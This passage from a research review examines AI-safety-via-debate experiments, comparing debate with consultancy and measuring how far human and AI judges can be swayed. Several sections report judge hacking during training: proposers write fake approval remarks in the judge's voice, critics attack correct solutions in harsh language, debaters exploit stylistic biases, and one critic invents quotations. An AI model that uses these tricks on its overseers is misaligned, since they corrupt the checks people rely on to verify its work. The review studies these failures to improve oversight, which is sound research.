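| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate scores barely moved. Nearly all the change came from consultancy, where the skeptical instructions had led the smaller judge to overrule correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the sounder estimate for this pair. The table can also be read favourably, since the smaller judge did as well as the larger one when it had a critic, which is what a method for weak judges should achieve. Elasky and colleagues did not repeat the puzzle experiments with the simpler prompt, so nobody knows whether those gains would shrink too.

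A faulty answer key can distort the results in the other direction. In an earlier trial by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges approved 90% of failing solutions after a debate and only 30% after seeing the solution alone. The group traced the problem to the tasks, and an automated review found faults in 57% of them. One task asks for a series covering 1 to 10 January inclusive, which is ten days. Both debaters produced ten entries and the judge correctly approved, but the test expected nine, so the approval was counted as an error.

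### A critic that is free to agree

A commenter on the post by Elasky and colleagues objected that this is not really debate. A debater in a zero-sum debate may have a strong incentive to attack a correct answer, but the critic here can simply agree with it. The commenter called the setup a "scaffolded grader", meaning a judge with an added checking step, and argued that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case.

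Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate was not adversarial, a design they chose partly to make the comparison with consultancy fairer. For future training, they propose to reward and penalise the two models when they disagree, do neither when they agree on a correct verdict, and penalise both when they agree on a wrong one. They intend to test this alongside the zero-sum version. Until then, their results support using an honest second opinion but do not show what happens when that opinion comes from a model trained to win.

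The same commenter questioned macro-F1 because it favours judges who approve and reject about equally often, and consultancy makes judges approve more. If half of the solutions are correct, a judge guessing at random scores 0.50 by approving half of them but only about 0.40 by approving nine tenths. The researchers checked this for the larger Qwen pair on code. Random judges with the observed approval rates would have scored 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy, a difference of about one point, compared with a measured gap of 14.

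Debate raised plain accuracy by 10.8 and 10.9 points on the two sets of puzzle results and by 7.6 points for the larger Qwen pair on code. On mathematics, the same Qwen pair gained 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 in accuracy. Debate improved the verdicts on wrong solutions, but there were too few of those verdicts to change the overall error rate much.

A second commenter pointed out that every judge came from the same family of models as its critic. A judge may more easily follow reasoning from a model in its own family, but both may also miss the same errors. The researchers thought the second effect was more likely and planned to test judges and critics from different families.

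### Letting the two sides change their minds

If most of the benefit comes from a capable second opinion, the two models may not need to argue. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* compares debate with a discussion in which two models look for the exact point where they disagree and may adopt each other's answer. The researchers took 620 questions from three expert-level sets, keeping only those that one model got right and the other got wrong. One pair of models was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. GPT-4o mini and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 judged the main comparison.

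| How the judge reached a verdict | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate over fixed answers | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Discussion in which models may change their answers | 62.1% |

Judges working alone had to choose from all the options, so their 19.6% is not comparable with the other rows. In a debate, one of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have been right half the time, and the judges did no better than that. They also did worse after a debate than after reading the same two models' independent arguments, which suggests that the exchange itself confused them.

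Discussion won in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets, but the judges contributed very little to that result. The two models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted that answer in 605 of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often discussion led the stronger models to the correct answer. Always trusting the better model of each pair, without discussion, would have given 64.6%.

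Debate did better by about 3 to 4 points with more capable judges, who could learn something from a dispute. The researchers also assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and say that discussion and debate are similarly vulnerable if one is not. A judge who accepts nearly every consensus has no protection when both models settle on the same wrong answer. Debate guarantees that one model argues against that answer, though the weakest judges in this experiment could not benefit from the opposing argument.

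## Can debaters win by exploiting the judge's biases?

A judge with all the information and skill needed to reach the right verdict may still choose the false answer because it fits the judge's existing opinion or because its defender sounds more authoritative. An opponent's objections correct such mistakes only if the judge takes them seriously. Researchers have studied this mostly with models not trained to win debates.

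### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The study used 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as one about whether cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge marked a claim as true or false and rated their confidence. The judge then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing for opposite sides or a single consultant arguing for a randomly assigned side, and answered again. A session took about 11 minutes.

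| Judges' accuracy, before → after | Debate (448 sessions) | Consultancy (448 sessions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, while skeptics were only 4.7 points more accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The groups differ because consultants made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate.

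The consultancy sessions also show how persuasive a single model can be. When a judge started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the judge switched 75% of the time. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge still switched 51% of the time. Mainstream judges went from a correct answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates.

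Judges were overconfident after both debate and consultancy. Their average squared error was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would give an error of 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate, and worse after consultancy.

The experiment is a weaker test of prejudice than it appears. Skeptics began only two to four points less accurate than mainstream judges, so a person's general attitude to the pandemic was a poor predictor of whether they would get a particular claim wrong. The 896 sessions also came from only 68 people, and repeated judgments by the same person are not independent.

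Rahman and colleagues also tried AI judges, and only these judges were given claims about climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, AI judges instructed to imitate particular people reached 78.5% after debate, compared with 69.8% for AI judges without such instructions.

### Topics that few people know about

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues chose topics where a person's general belief made a specific mistake more likely. For example, someone who thinks that no reliable supersonic aircraft has ever existed will probably also think that American policy in the 1970s only funded exploratory research, when in fact the government banned supersonic passenger flights. The researchers wrote 100 such pairs of statements on ten topics and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair. They collected 507 human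 judgments across five experiments, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy.

In the main result, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) chose the true statement before the debate, and 53 (57.6%) chose it afterwards. Nineteen people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, a difference that remains significant after correction for the number of tests. Most of the improvement came from the 45 people who began with the wrong general belief, whose accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%.

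Eighty other people questioned a consultant. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58 to 68.

These small samples limit what the percentages can show. The debate clearly changed minds in the right direction, but it did not clearly leave judges better than chance, because coin tosses would get at least 53 out of 92 right about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The final gap of about nine points between the groups could easily arise by chance.

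Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people about a different subtopic from the one they had seen debated, and 58.4% answered correctly, which again is not significantly better than guessing. The researchers take the similar score as a sign that the corrections carry over to related questions. But the comparison is uncertain by about 14 points in either direction, so the data are also consistent with a substantial drop in accuracy.

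AI judges started from a much stronger position, probably because their training text had covered the facts.

| AI judge, with no instructions about what to believe | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

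Of these changes, only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma are statistically significant. The small Gemma model's accuracy fell from nearly three quarters to about chance. AI judges also gained little from debate in some of the code and logic tests by Elasky and colleagues, but Gemma's large loss is a different problem because the dishonest debater talked the judge out of correct answers.

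In another condition, the researchers told AI judges to hold a true or false general belief. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, so hearing the truth defended did not help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept to its role could therefore look prejudiced without having been persuaded of anything.

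### Winning through style

A debater can also exploit how people react to the way an argument is presented. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this with four short detective stories in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. In each debate, one model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Neither could invent evidence, and the judge had not read the story.

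The researchers wrote one plain debate per story, then rewrote one side's later speeches in four styles:

- anchoring, which leans on information the judge heard early
- verbosity, which makes the case longer
- fallacies, such as offering a false choice between two explanations
- jargon, which adds technical or legal language without adding substance

For each of the four plain debates, they made four versions in each of four styles, two favouring the culprit's accuser and two favouring the other side. Including the plain debates, this gave 68 debates. Each of 369 people read one and named the suspect they thought was guilty.

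On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If a plain debate would split judges evenly, a debater using one of these styles would win about 58.6% of the time. No single style had a significant effect:

| Style | Shift towards the side using it (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
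| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

Fewer than 80 people saw each style, which is too few to show which styles work. The verbose versions also contained an extra supporting reason, so some judges may have responded to that instead of the length.

The estimate also depends on how the researchers chose the debates. Six AI models first judged each rewritten debate. The researchers kept it only if at least one model switched towards the rewritten side and none switched away. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6-point estimate therefore comes only from rewrites that had already swayed at least one model, and unselected rewrites in the same styles would probably have a smaller effect.

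The filter may have been quite loose, though. Suppose three of the six models favour each side of the plain debate, and a meaningless change of wording flips each verdict 10% of the time. There is a 27.1% chance that at least one of the three models opposed to the rewritten side switches to it, and a 72.9% chance that none of its three supporters switches away. A rewrite with no real effect would therefore pass about one time in five. Other rewrites may have passed because they happened to make a better argument. To separate the effect of style from that of better arguments, researchers could regenerate plain speeches until they passed the same test, then compare them with the stylised ones.

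Training also selects for whatever wins, so in that respect a sample of successful manipulations is more relevant than a sample of first attempts. A trained debater would have far more attempts and could adapt to the judge who decides the debate. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debate training leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict what the debaters can do. Liu and colleagues instructed their models to use the styles, so their experiment does not test whether training would produce them.

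A shift towards style does not by itself mean that lies win. If both debaters learn to use jargon equally well, the effects may largely cancel. The honest side then needs some remaining advantage, and in these debates it had very little. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, an average of about 52%.

The researchers attribute that difference to speaking order. But the debater who accused the culprit always spoke first in the same two mysteries and second in the other two, so the first pair may have been easier.

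People who noticed the manipulation resisted it better. The 88 participants who correctly named the manipulated side sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But participants named the side after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side manipulative because they had already decided against it. Among the 242 people who explained their decision, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time and the others 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence and to unanswered objections, as some researchers have proposed for courts.

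### Whether it helps to believe what one argues

Honest debaters might still beat a rival with a better style if they are naturally more convincing. Several of the researchers behind the supersonic aircraft debates had looked for this advantage a year earlier, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Their questions were moral dilemmas and contested opinions, which have no answer key, so they compared each debater's position with the debater's own beliefs instead of with the truth.

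They asked four models about 300 such questions, five times each, and took each model's most frequent answer as its belief. They reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, leaving 145. The four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) debated these in every pairing and from both sides, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. All four won more often when they argued for their own belief.

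Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge's own opinions could also explain the result. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same position on a given question 84.5% of the time, whoever argued for it. If it shares most of its moral opinions with the four debaters, which is plausible for models with similar training, then a debater that argues for its own belief is usually also arguing for the judge's. The result would then reflect the judge's bias rather than an advantage for sincerity.

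Two other results are hard to reconcile with sincere debaters having an advantage. A separate model, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments without knowing what the debaters believed, and rated those that contradicted the debater's own belief as clearer and more relevant. And when the researchers described a judge who disagreed with a debater and let the debater choose which side to argue, it often chose the judge's side.

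When debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings. Liu and colleagues report the opposite order effect for people. Developers can cancel either bias by having the judge read each debate in both orders, at least when the debaters write their speeches simultaneously.

### Steering the debate towards a blind spot

A judge who is almost always right may still be predictably wrong about a few things. These errors can matter more than the judge's average accuracy suggests, because a debater can steer the debate toward them.

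Suppose the earlier prime-counting debate now covers the numbers up to 64, and the judge wrongly believes that 51 is prime. There are 18 primes in the range, but Alice says 19. At every split, she assigns the extra prime to the part that includes 51 and counts the other part correctly, so Bob can only follow her into the part with 51. After six splits, Alice claims that 51 is prime, and the judge agrees. Alice wins every time she tries this, even though the judge is wrong about only one of the 64 numbers.

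Bob could correct the judge in this debate by pointing out that 3 × 17 = 51. It is much harder to correct a judge who trusts confident witnesses too much, or who cannot believe that a respected institution made a mistake.

*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) makes a general version of this argument, according to Carro and colleagues. A judge's systematic mistakes are more serious than random ones because they can let a dishonest debater win. The judge's accuracy therefore matters on the claims a debater can steer the debate towards, rather than on a typical claim.

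One response is to change the rules so that no argument may depend on just a few of the judge's answers. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* describes a version in which Bob may overwrite the judge's answers to a small share ε of possible questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that holds up no matter which answers Bob overwrites.

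With ε = 1/64, Bob can overwrite the judge's answer about 51, so Alice's false total fails. But an honest Alice who says 18 also loses, because Bob can change the total by overwriting the answer about any single number. She can still defend the claim that fewer than half of the numbers up to 64 are prime, because changing one answer doesn't make it false. Under this rule, as in prover-estimator debate, an honest debater can lose when defending a true claim whose support is fragile. It is unclear how well the rule works for debaters with limited computing power.

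### What a jury can correct

Voudouris and colleagues also suggest replacing the single judge with a varied jury. Suppose each of five jurors is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. The majority is right if at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837.

The jury is right 84% of the time if its five jurors make mistakes independently. If they always make the same mistakes, it is right 70% of the time, the same as a single juror.

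Real jurors probably fall in between. Suppose they share a prejudice that makes all of them wrong on 20% of questions, and each is independently right 87.5% of the time on the rest. Each juror is still right 70% of the time overall. The jury is right on 98.4% of the questions the prejudice doesn't affect and none of the others, or 79% overall. Adding jurors can never raise this above 80%. A debater who can steer every debate towards the shared prejudice wins every time, despite the jury's average accuracy of 79%.

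Choosing jurors who don't all share the prejudice makes a large difference on those questions:

| Jurors out of five with the prejudice | How often the jury is right when the question triggers it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.4% |
| 1 | 92.1% |
| 2 | 67.0% |
| 3 or more | 0% |

Here the jurors without the prejudice are again right 87.5% of the time. But a developer has to know which prejudices to vary, and the most dangerous may be ones nobody has noticed.

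AI jurors seem to share many errors. *SLMJury* (2026), which compared how well small language models judge whether answers are correct, formed every possible jury of three from its five best models. The best jury was right only slightly more often than the best single model (89.61% vs. 89.55%).

The human evidence is more encouraging but indirect. After their experiments, Carro and colleagues grouped 216 of their participants into 72 trios whose members had read the same debate. The majority's verdict was right in 43.1% of trios before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident members raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, a difference of only two trios after the debate. In the three experiments the trios came from, 54% to 63% of individuals were right after the debate, so most of the improvement came from the debate rather than the voting.

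Discussion did not help human jurors. In groups of two to four, accuracy was 63.0% after the debate and 62.2% after the participants discussed it. Among people who discussed the question with two AI models, accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%. Both changes could be due to chance.

Discussion could make AI jurors less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Jurors in the minority tended to give in whether or not they were right. In panels of three copies that did not have to agree, minority jurors abandoned their belief 25.8% of the time when they had received the true one and 17.7% of the time when they had received the false one.

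Panels of seven drawn from different models, with different personal backgrounds written into their instructions, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. The researchers changed the models and the backgrounds together, so they cannot say which helped, and they did not test voting in varied panels. Their debaters also defended statements fixed in advance, so the researchers did not test the case that most worries Voudouris and colleagues, in which debaters steer towards a panel's shared blind spots.

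## Does training on debate make answers more accurate?

Most of the debaters described so far were models told to debate but not trained for it. A model trained for a long time against one judge may learn to argue better or to trick the judge, and the only way to find out which is to train one. A few teams have now trained debaters, and two of them also measured whether the model's own answers improved.

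### Why judge accuracy and answer accuracy can move apart

In a post about their Google DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues explain that a developer would keep only the proposer's first answer once the model is in use. Better judging is therefore useful only if it makes those answers more accurate.

The two can even move in opposite directions. Let *a* again be the share of answers that are correct, *n* the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects, and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge wrongly accepts. Then

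judge accuracy = *a*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*).

A correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − *n* and a wrong one earns *f*, so the reward for being right exceeds the reward for being wrong by

1 − *n* − *f*.

Training favours correct answers as long as this number is positive. Here is an invented example in which the judge gets much worse while the answers get better:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
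|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 60% | 80% |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 30% | 10% |
| Judge accuracy | 82% | 50% |
| Extra reward for a correct answer | 0.6 | 0.3 |

By the end the judge is right only half the time, but a correct answer still earns more reward than a wrong one. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, compares this to ordinary training, where a fixed, imperfect reward model can still improve the model being trained if its scores are informative on average.

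Training can also fail to make answers more accurate even when the judge is highly accurate beforehand. If debaters occasionally use a trick that fools the judge, training can make them use it more and more often.

### An early gain on hidden stories

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the QuALITY reading questions in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, with the story hidden from the judge. One debater defended the correct answer and the other the most tempting wrong one, and each gave two speeches. Anthropic's trial a year earlier had also raised judge accuracy on these questions, but probably by training the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael kept the judge fixed while they trained the debaters.

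The debaters were copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches. The researchers continued the debate from both and scored each speech by the judge's average confidence, at the end, in the debater who gave it. They then trained the model for two rounds, each on 7,512 new pairs of speeches, using a version of direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two outputs more likely. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts because the original sided with a consultant 72% of the time.

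The trained model won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the model before this training. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters. Training a consultant in the same way also made it more convincing, but did not make the judge more accurate.

Arnesen and colleagues then varied what the judge read, to find out where debate's advantage came from:

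| What the judge reads | Judge accuracy, averaged over training |
|---|---|
| One consultant, assigned either side | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, judged separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each side, judged together | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

The two sides could reply to each other only in the debate, and its row is just two points above the previous one. Debates in which each side gave one speech, with no replies, produced equally accurate verdicts. The gain from training therefore probably came from evidence rather than rebuttal. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training, which helps any judge who can't read it.

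The consultants seem to have learned habits that suited one judge. The researchers showed the same speeches to a second judge, an untrained GPT-4o. Across stages of training, the debaters' success with one judge correlated at 0.98 with their success with the other, but for the consultants the correlation was only 0.51.

These results all concern judge accuracy. The study could not test whether training improved the debaters' answers, because the experimenters assigned the sides and the debaters never chose an answer.

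### Selecting the best arguments instead of training

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment studied answer accuracy using best-of-N, a stand-in for training that takes less compute. A model writes many answers, and the experimenter keeps the one the judge scores highest. Like training, this makes winning answers more common, but it doesn't change the model.

For each question, the researchers collected 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. They could then calculate how any amount of selection would work out. If *n* draws come from a pool of *N* answers, the chance of keeping the answer ranked *i*-th from the bottom is

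(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 answers and ten draws, the top answer's share rises from 2% to 18%. To include a critic, the researchers selected the critiques that most lowered the judge's score for each solution, then the solutions that scored best after those critiques.

The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning mode off, and the main judge was a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet usually failed but sometimes solved.

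| Change | Programming | Grid puzzles | Formal proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone | Judge approves more, accuracy falls | Accuracy rises by about 20 points | Signs of judge hacking |
| Adding an ordinary critic | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises |
| Adding an ordinary rebuttal | Accuracy rises further | Accuracy rises further | Accuracy falls |
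| Selecting the strongest critiques and rebuttals as well | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

On the proofs, letting the proposer think for longer worked better than debate. On the other two tasks, debate worked better than longer thinking.

The last row fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on both sides improving together. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques raised accuracy a lot, while picking out the most damaging critique added very little except on programming with rebuttals. This means the extra critiques helped mostly by reducing the noise in the judge's scores.

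One pair of critiques also shows that the judge's score can track the quality of an argument only loosely. The critiques are of a program meant to calculate the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a branching diagram. In the simplest useful case, the walk starts in the middle of three points in a row. It reaches one end in 1 step, then takes an average of 4 more to reach the other. The correct answer is therefore 5, but the program gives 6.

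The weaker critic calculated 6 and conceded that the program was right in this case, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. The stronger critic calculated 4 and called that a decisive counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. That verdict was correct, and Arcadia Alignment presents it as a success for the stronger critic, but both critics got the sum wrong. The stronger one won because its wrong answer happened to differ from the program's.

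The researchers leave open the possibility that training the critic helps. Their estimates were too noisy to detect a small benefit, and best-of-N applies much weaker optimization pressure than long training. Best-of-N also works on each question separately, so a trick found on one problem can't carry over to the next.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues discuss a smaller experiment from the same year that trained both debaters and measured the accuracy of their answers. The debaters were copies of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, and the judge was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. The debaters worked on the harder problems in MATH, a collection from school mathematics competitions. The experiment compared four setups: RLVR, a proposer with no critic, a debate with one critique, and a longer debate in which the proposer replied to the critique and the critic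 responded again.

Answer accuracy rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate ended with higher accuracy than the proposer with no critic, but lower accuracy than RLVR. When the judge was a copy of the debaters' own model, all the runs ended with similar accuracy, because that judge could tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

Meanwhile, the Llama judge's accuracy in the longer debates dropped sharply after about 50 training steps, as it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, often by insisting that a sound one was incomplete. It also learned to agree with the proposer in its first speech and attack in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same thing happened more slowly with the stronger judge.

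The rules encouraged this, because the critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, even a correct one, and it always spoke last.

The answers could still improve because of how the training used the reward. The proposer attempted each problem eight times, and training compared each attempt's reward with the average of the eight. In the invented numbers from the first table, correct attempts get 0.9 early in training and wrong ones get 0.3. If four of the eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.6, so a correct attempt is 0.3 above it. Late in training, the rewards fall to 0.4 and 0.1. With the same four correct, the average is 0.25, and a correct attempt is still 0.15 above it. A critic that lowers every reward equally doesn't change this comparison, and one that lowers the rewards of correct answers more, as in this example, shrinks their advantage but doesn't reverse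 it.

The signal would disappear if the critic won every time, since all eight attempts would then earn nothing.

The plotted results come from one random seed, so a second run might rank the methods differently. The researchers also put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the proposer alone. They told the debaters to seek the truth but didn't test how much that instruction mattered. The experiment is better evidence that critics learn to pressure a weak judge than that debate produces better answers.

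### Debate against a weaker Gemini judge

The August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues is the most thorough test so far. It includes the RLAIF run on competition mathematics described at the start, in which accuracy peaked and then fell. The debate runs added a critic, played by the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. In both roles, the model could reason privately before writing the text that the judge saw.

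The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each debate eight times. If it accepted the solution six of those times, the proposer earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward for exceeding it.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF (judge, no critic) | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
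| Debate (judge and critic) | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near the peak |
| RLVR (answer key) | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Before rounding, debate gained 2.11 points on RLAIF, and RLVR gained 4.67. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%.

That percentage is uncertain because it is one small difference divided by another, and the larger difference depends on a single RLVR run. If RLVR had peaked one point higher or lower, the percentage would have been 37% or 57%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they say this is overconfident because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

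The difference after the peak matters more, because a developer without the answer key would not know when to stop the RLAIF run. Comparing peaks therefore makes RLAIF look better than it would be when answers are hard to check. Training for too long reduces accuracy much less with debate.

### What the models learned

The researchers tracked the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 70 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is right 80% of the time, but its coefficient is only 0.40 because it misses most of the errors. The coefficient fell steadily under RLAIF and held up for much longer under debate.

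Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments that approved its own work, written as if by the judge or an imaginary opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, nine letters arrive during the day, each placed on top of the pile, and a secretary always types the top one. At lunchtime, a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed. The task is to count the possibilities for which letters remain and the order in which the secretary will type them. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first, so it counted only which of the first seven letters could remain and got 2⁷ = 128. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after the secretary has typed some of the remaining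 letters. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every possible pile gives 704. The proposer also invented remarks in which the opponent found no flaws and the judge was satisfied, and the real judge then accepted 128.

With a critic, the proposer did not develop these habits, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty. The critic learned to point out steps that the proposer had actually skipped, which convinced the judge. It also learned to complain about ambiguous wording, which seldom won a majority. Early on it often agreed that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. One critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and another to attack, but both ended up attacking.

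To check whether self-play was cycling through strategies without overall improvement, the researchers paired proposers and critics from different stages of training. Both improved early, then levelled off after about 40% of the run, and no clear cycles appeared.

Kenton and colleagues don't know why debate didn't reach the accuracy of RLVR. One possible cause, suggested by a side experiment, is that the critic could often learn which answer was right without learning to persuade the judge. They trained the critic alone, using the answer key, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. It improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict.

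### When an extra round helps

Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals hardly changed a judge's verdicts, but left open whether rebuttals would matter in training. The DeepMind results suggest that the answer depends on the judge. With the normal judge, letting the proposer reply to the critique gave no advantage.

The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. This judge was much easier to hack. Adding a critique raised its accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised it further, nearly to that of the normal judge with a single critique.

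In the debates, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer replied in bold and capital letters. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

### Debaters told to mislead

In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give a convincing wrong answer. It complied at first, and sometimes wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Accuracy started very low but recovered to about its usual peak. The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than hiding an error.

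This recovery also happened without a critic, so it can't be attributed to debate. As before, the judge remained more reliable with debate, and accuracy peaked higher.

With the weakened judge, the researchers also told the critic to push for the wrong verdict. This critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge kept believing it, yet the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. That fits the earlier point that answers can improve under a judge that makes many mistakes. The researchers acknowledge that this is a mild test of dishonesty, because an instruction is much easier to train away than a goal the model has already learned.

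### Remedies that failed

Kenton and colleagues tried several ways to stop the proposer from exploiting the judge that used less compute. When they showed the judge two solutions and asked for the better one, the proposer learned to exploit it faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then fell faster than in the ordinary RLAIF run.

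Debate did no better than RLAIF when draws were allowed or when the critic wasn't trained. The second result conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's finding that an ordinary, unoptimised critic was enough. The DeepMind tests were preliminary, so the conflict may disappear with further testing. But it has a plausible explanation: a proposer in a long training run can learn which errors a fixed critic misses and repeat them on every problem, which best-of-N can't do.

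Another DeepMind result supports that explanation. When a model trained with an answer key, its reward was much higher on the problems it trained on than on new ones. With an AI judge, this difference was much smaller. The researchers suggest that mathematical skill is partly specific to each problem, whereas a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem.

### Word limits and the balance between the players

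The debate results all depended on a limit on the length of critiques. In early runs without one, critiques kept getting longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge treated length as a sign of quality. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy then collapsed, as one would expect if the proposer loses whatever it writes.

The critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before responding, whereas the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. Some advantage is useful because it forces the proposer to write a very convincing solution, but too much leaves the proposer with nothing to learn from.

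All three word limits gave similar accuracy, so the exact limit does not seem to matter within that range. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, and the most important errors on hard questions are likely to be subtle. The limit also did not make the critic honest. The critic still used bold type and capitals and told the judge that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

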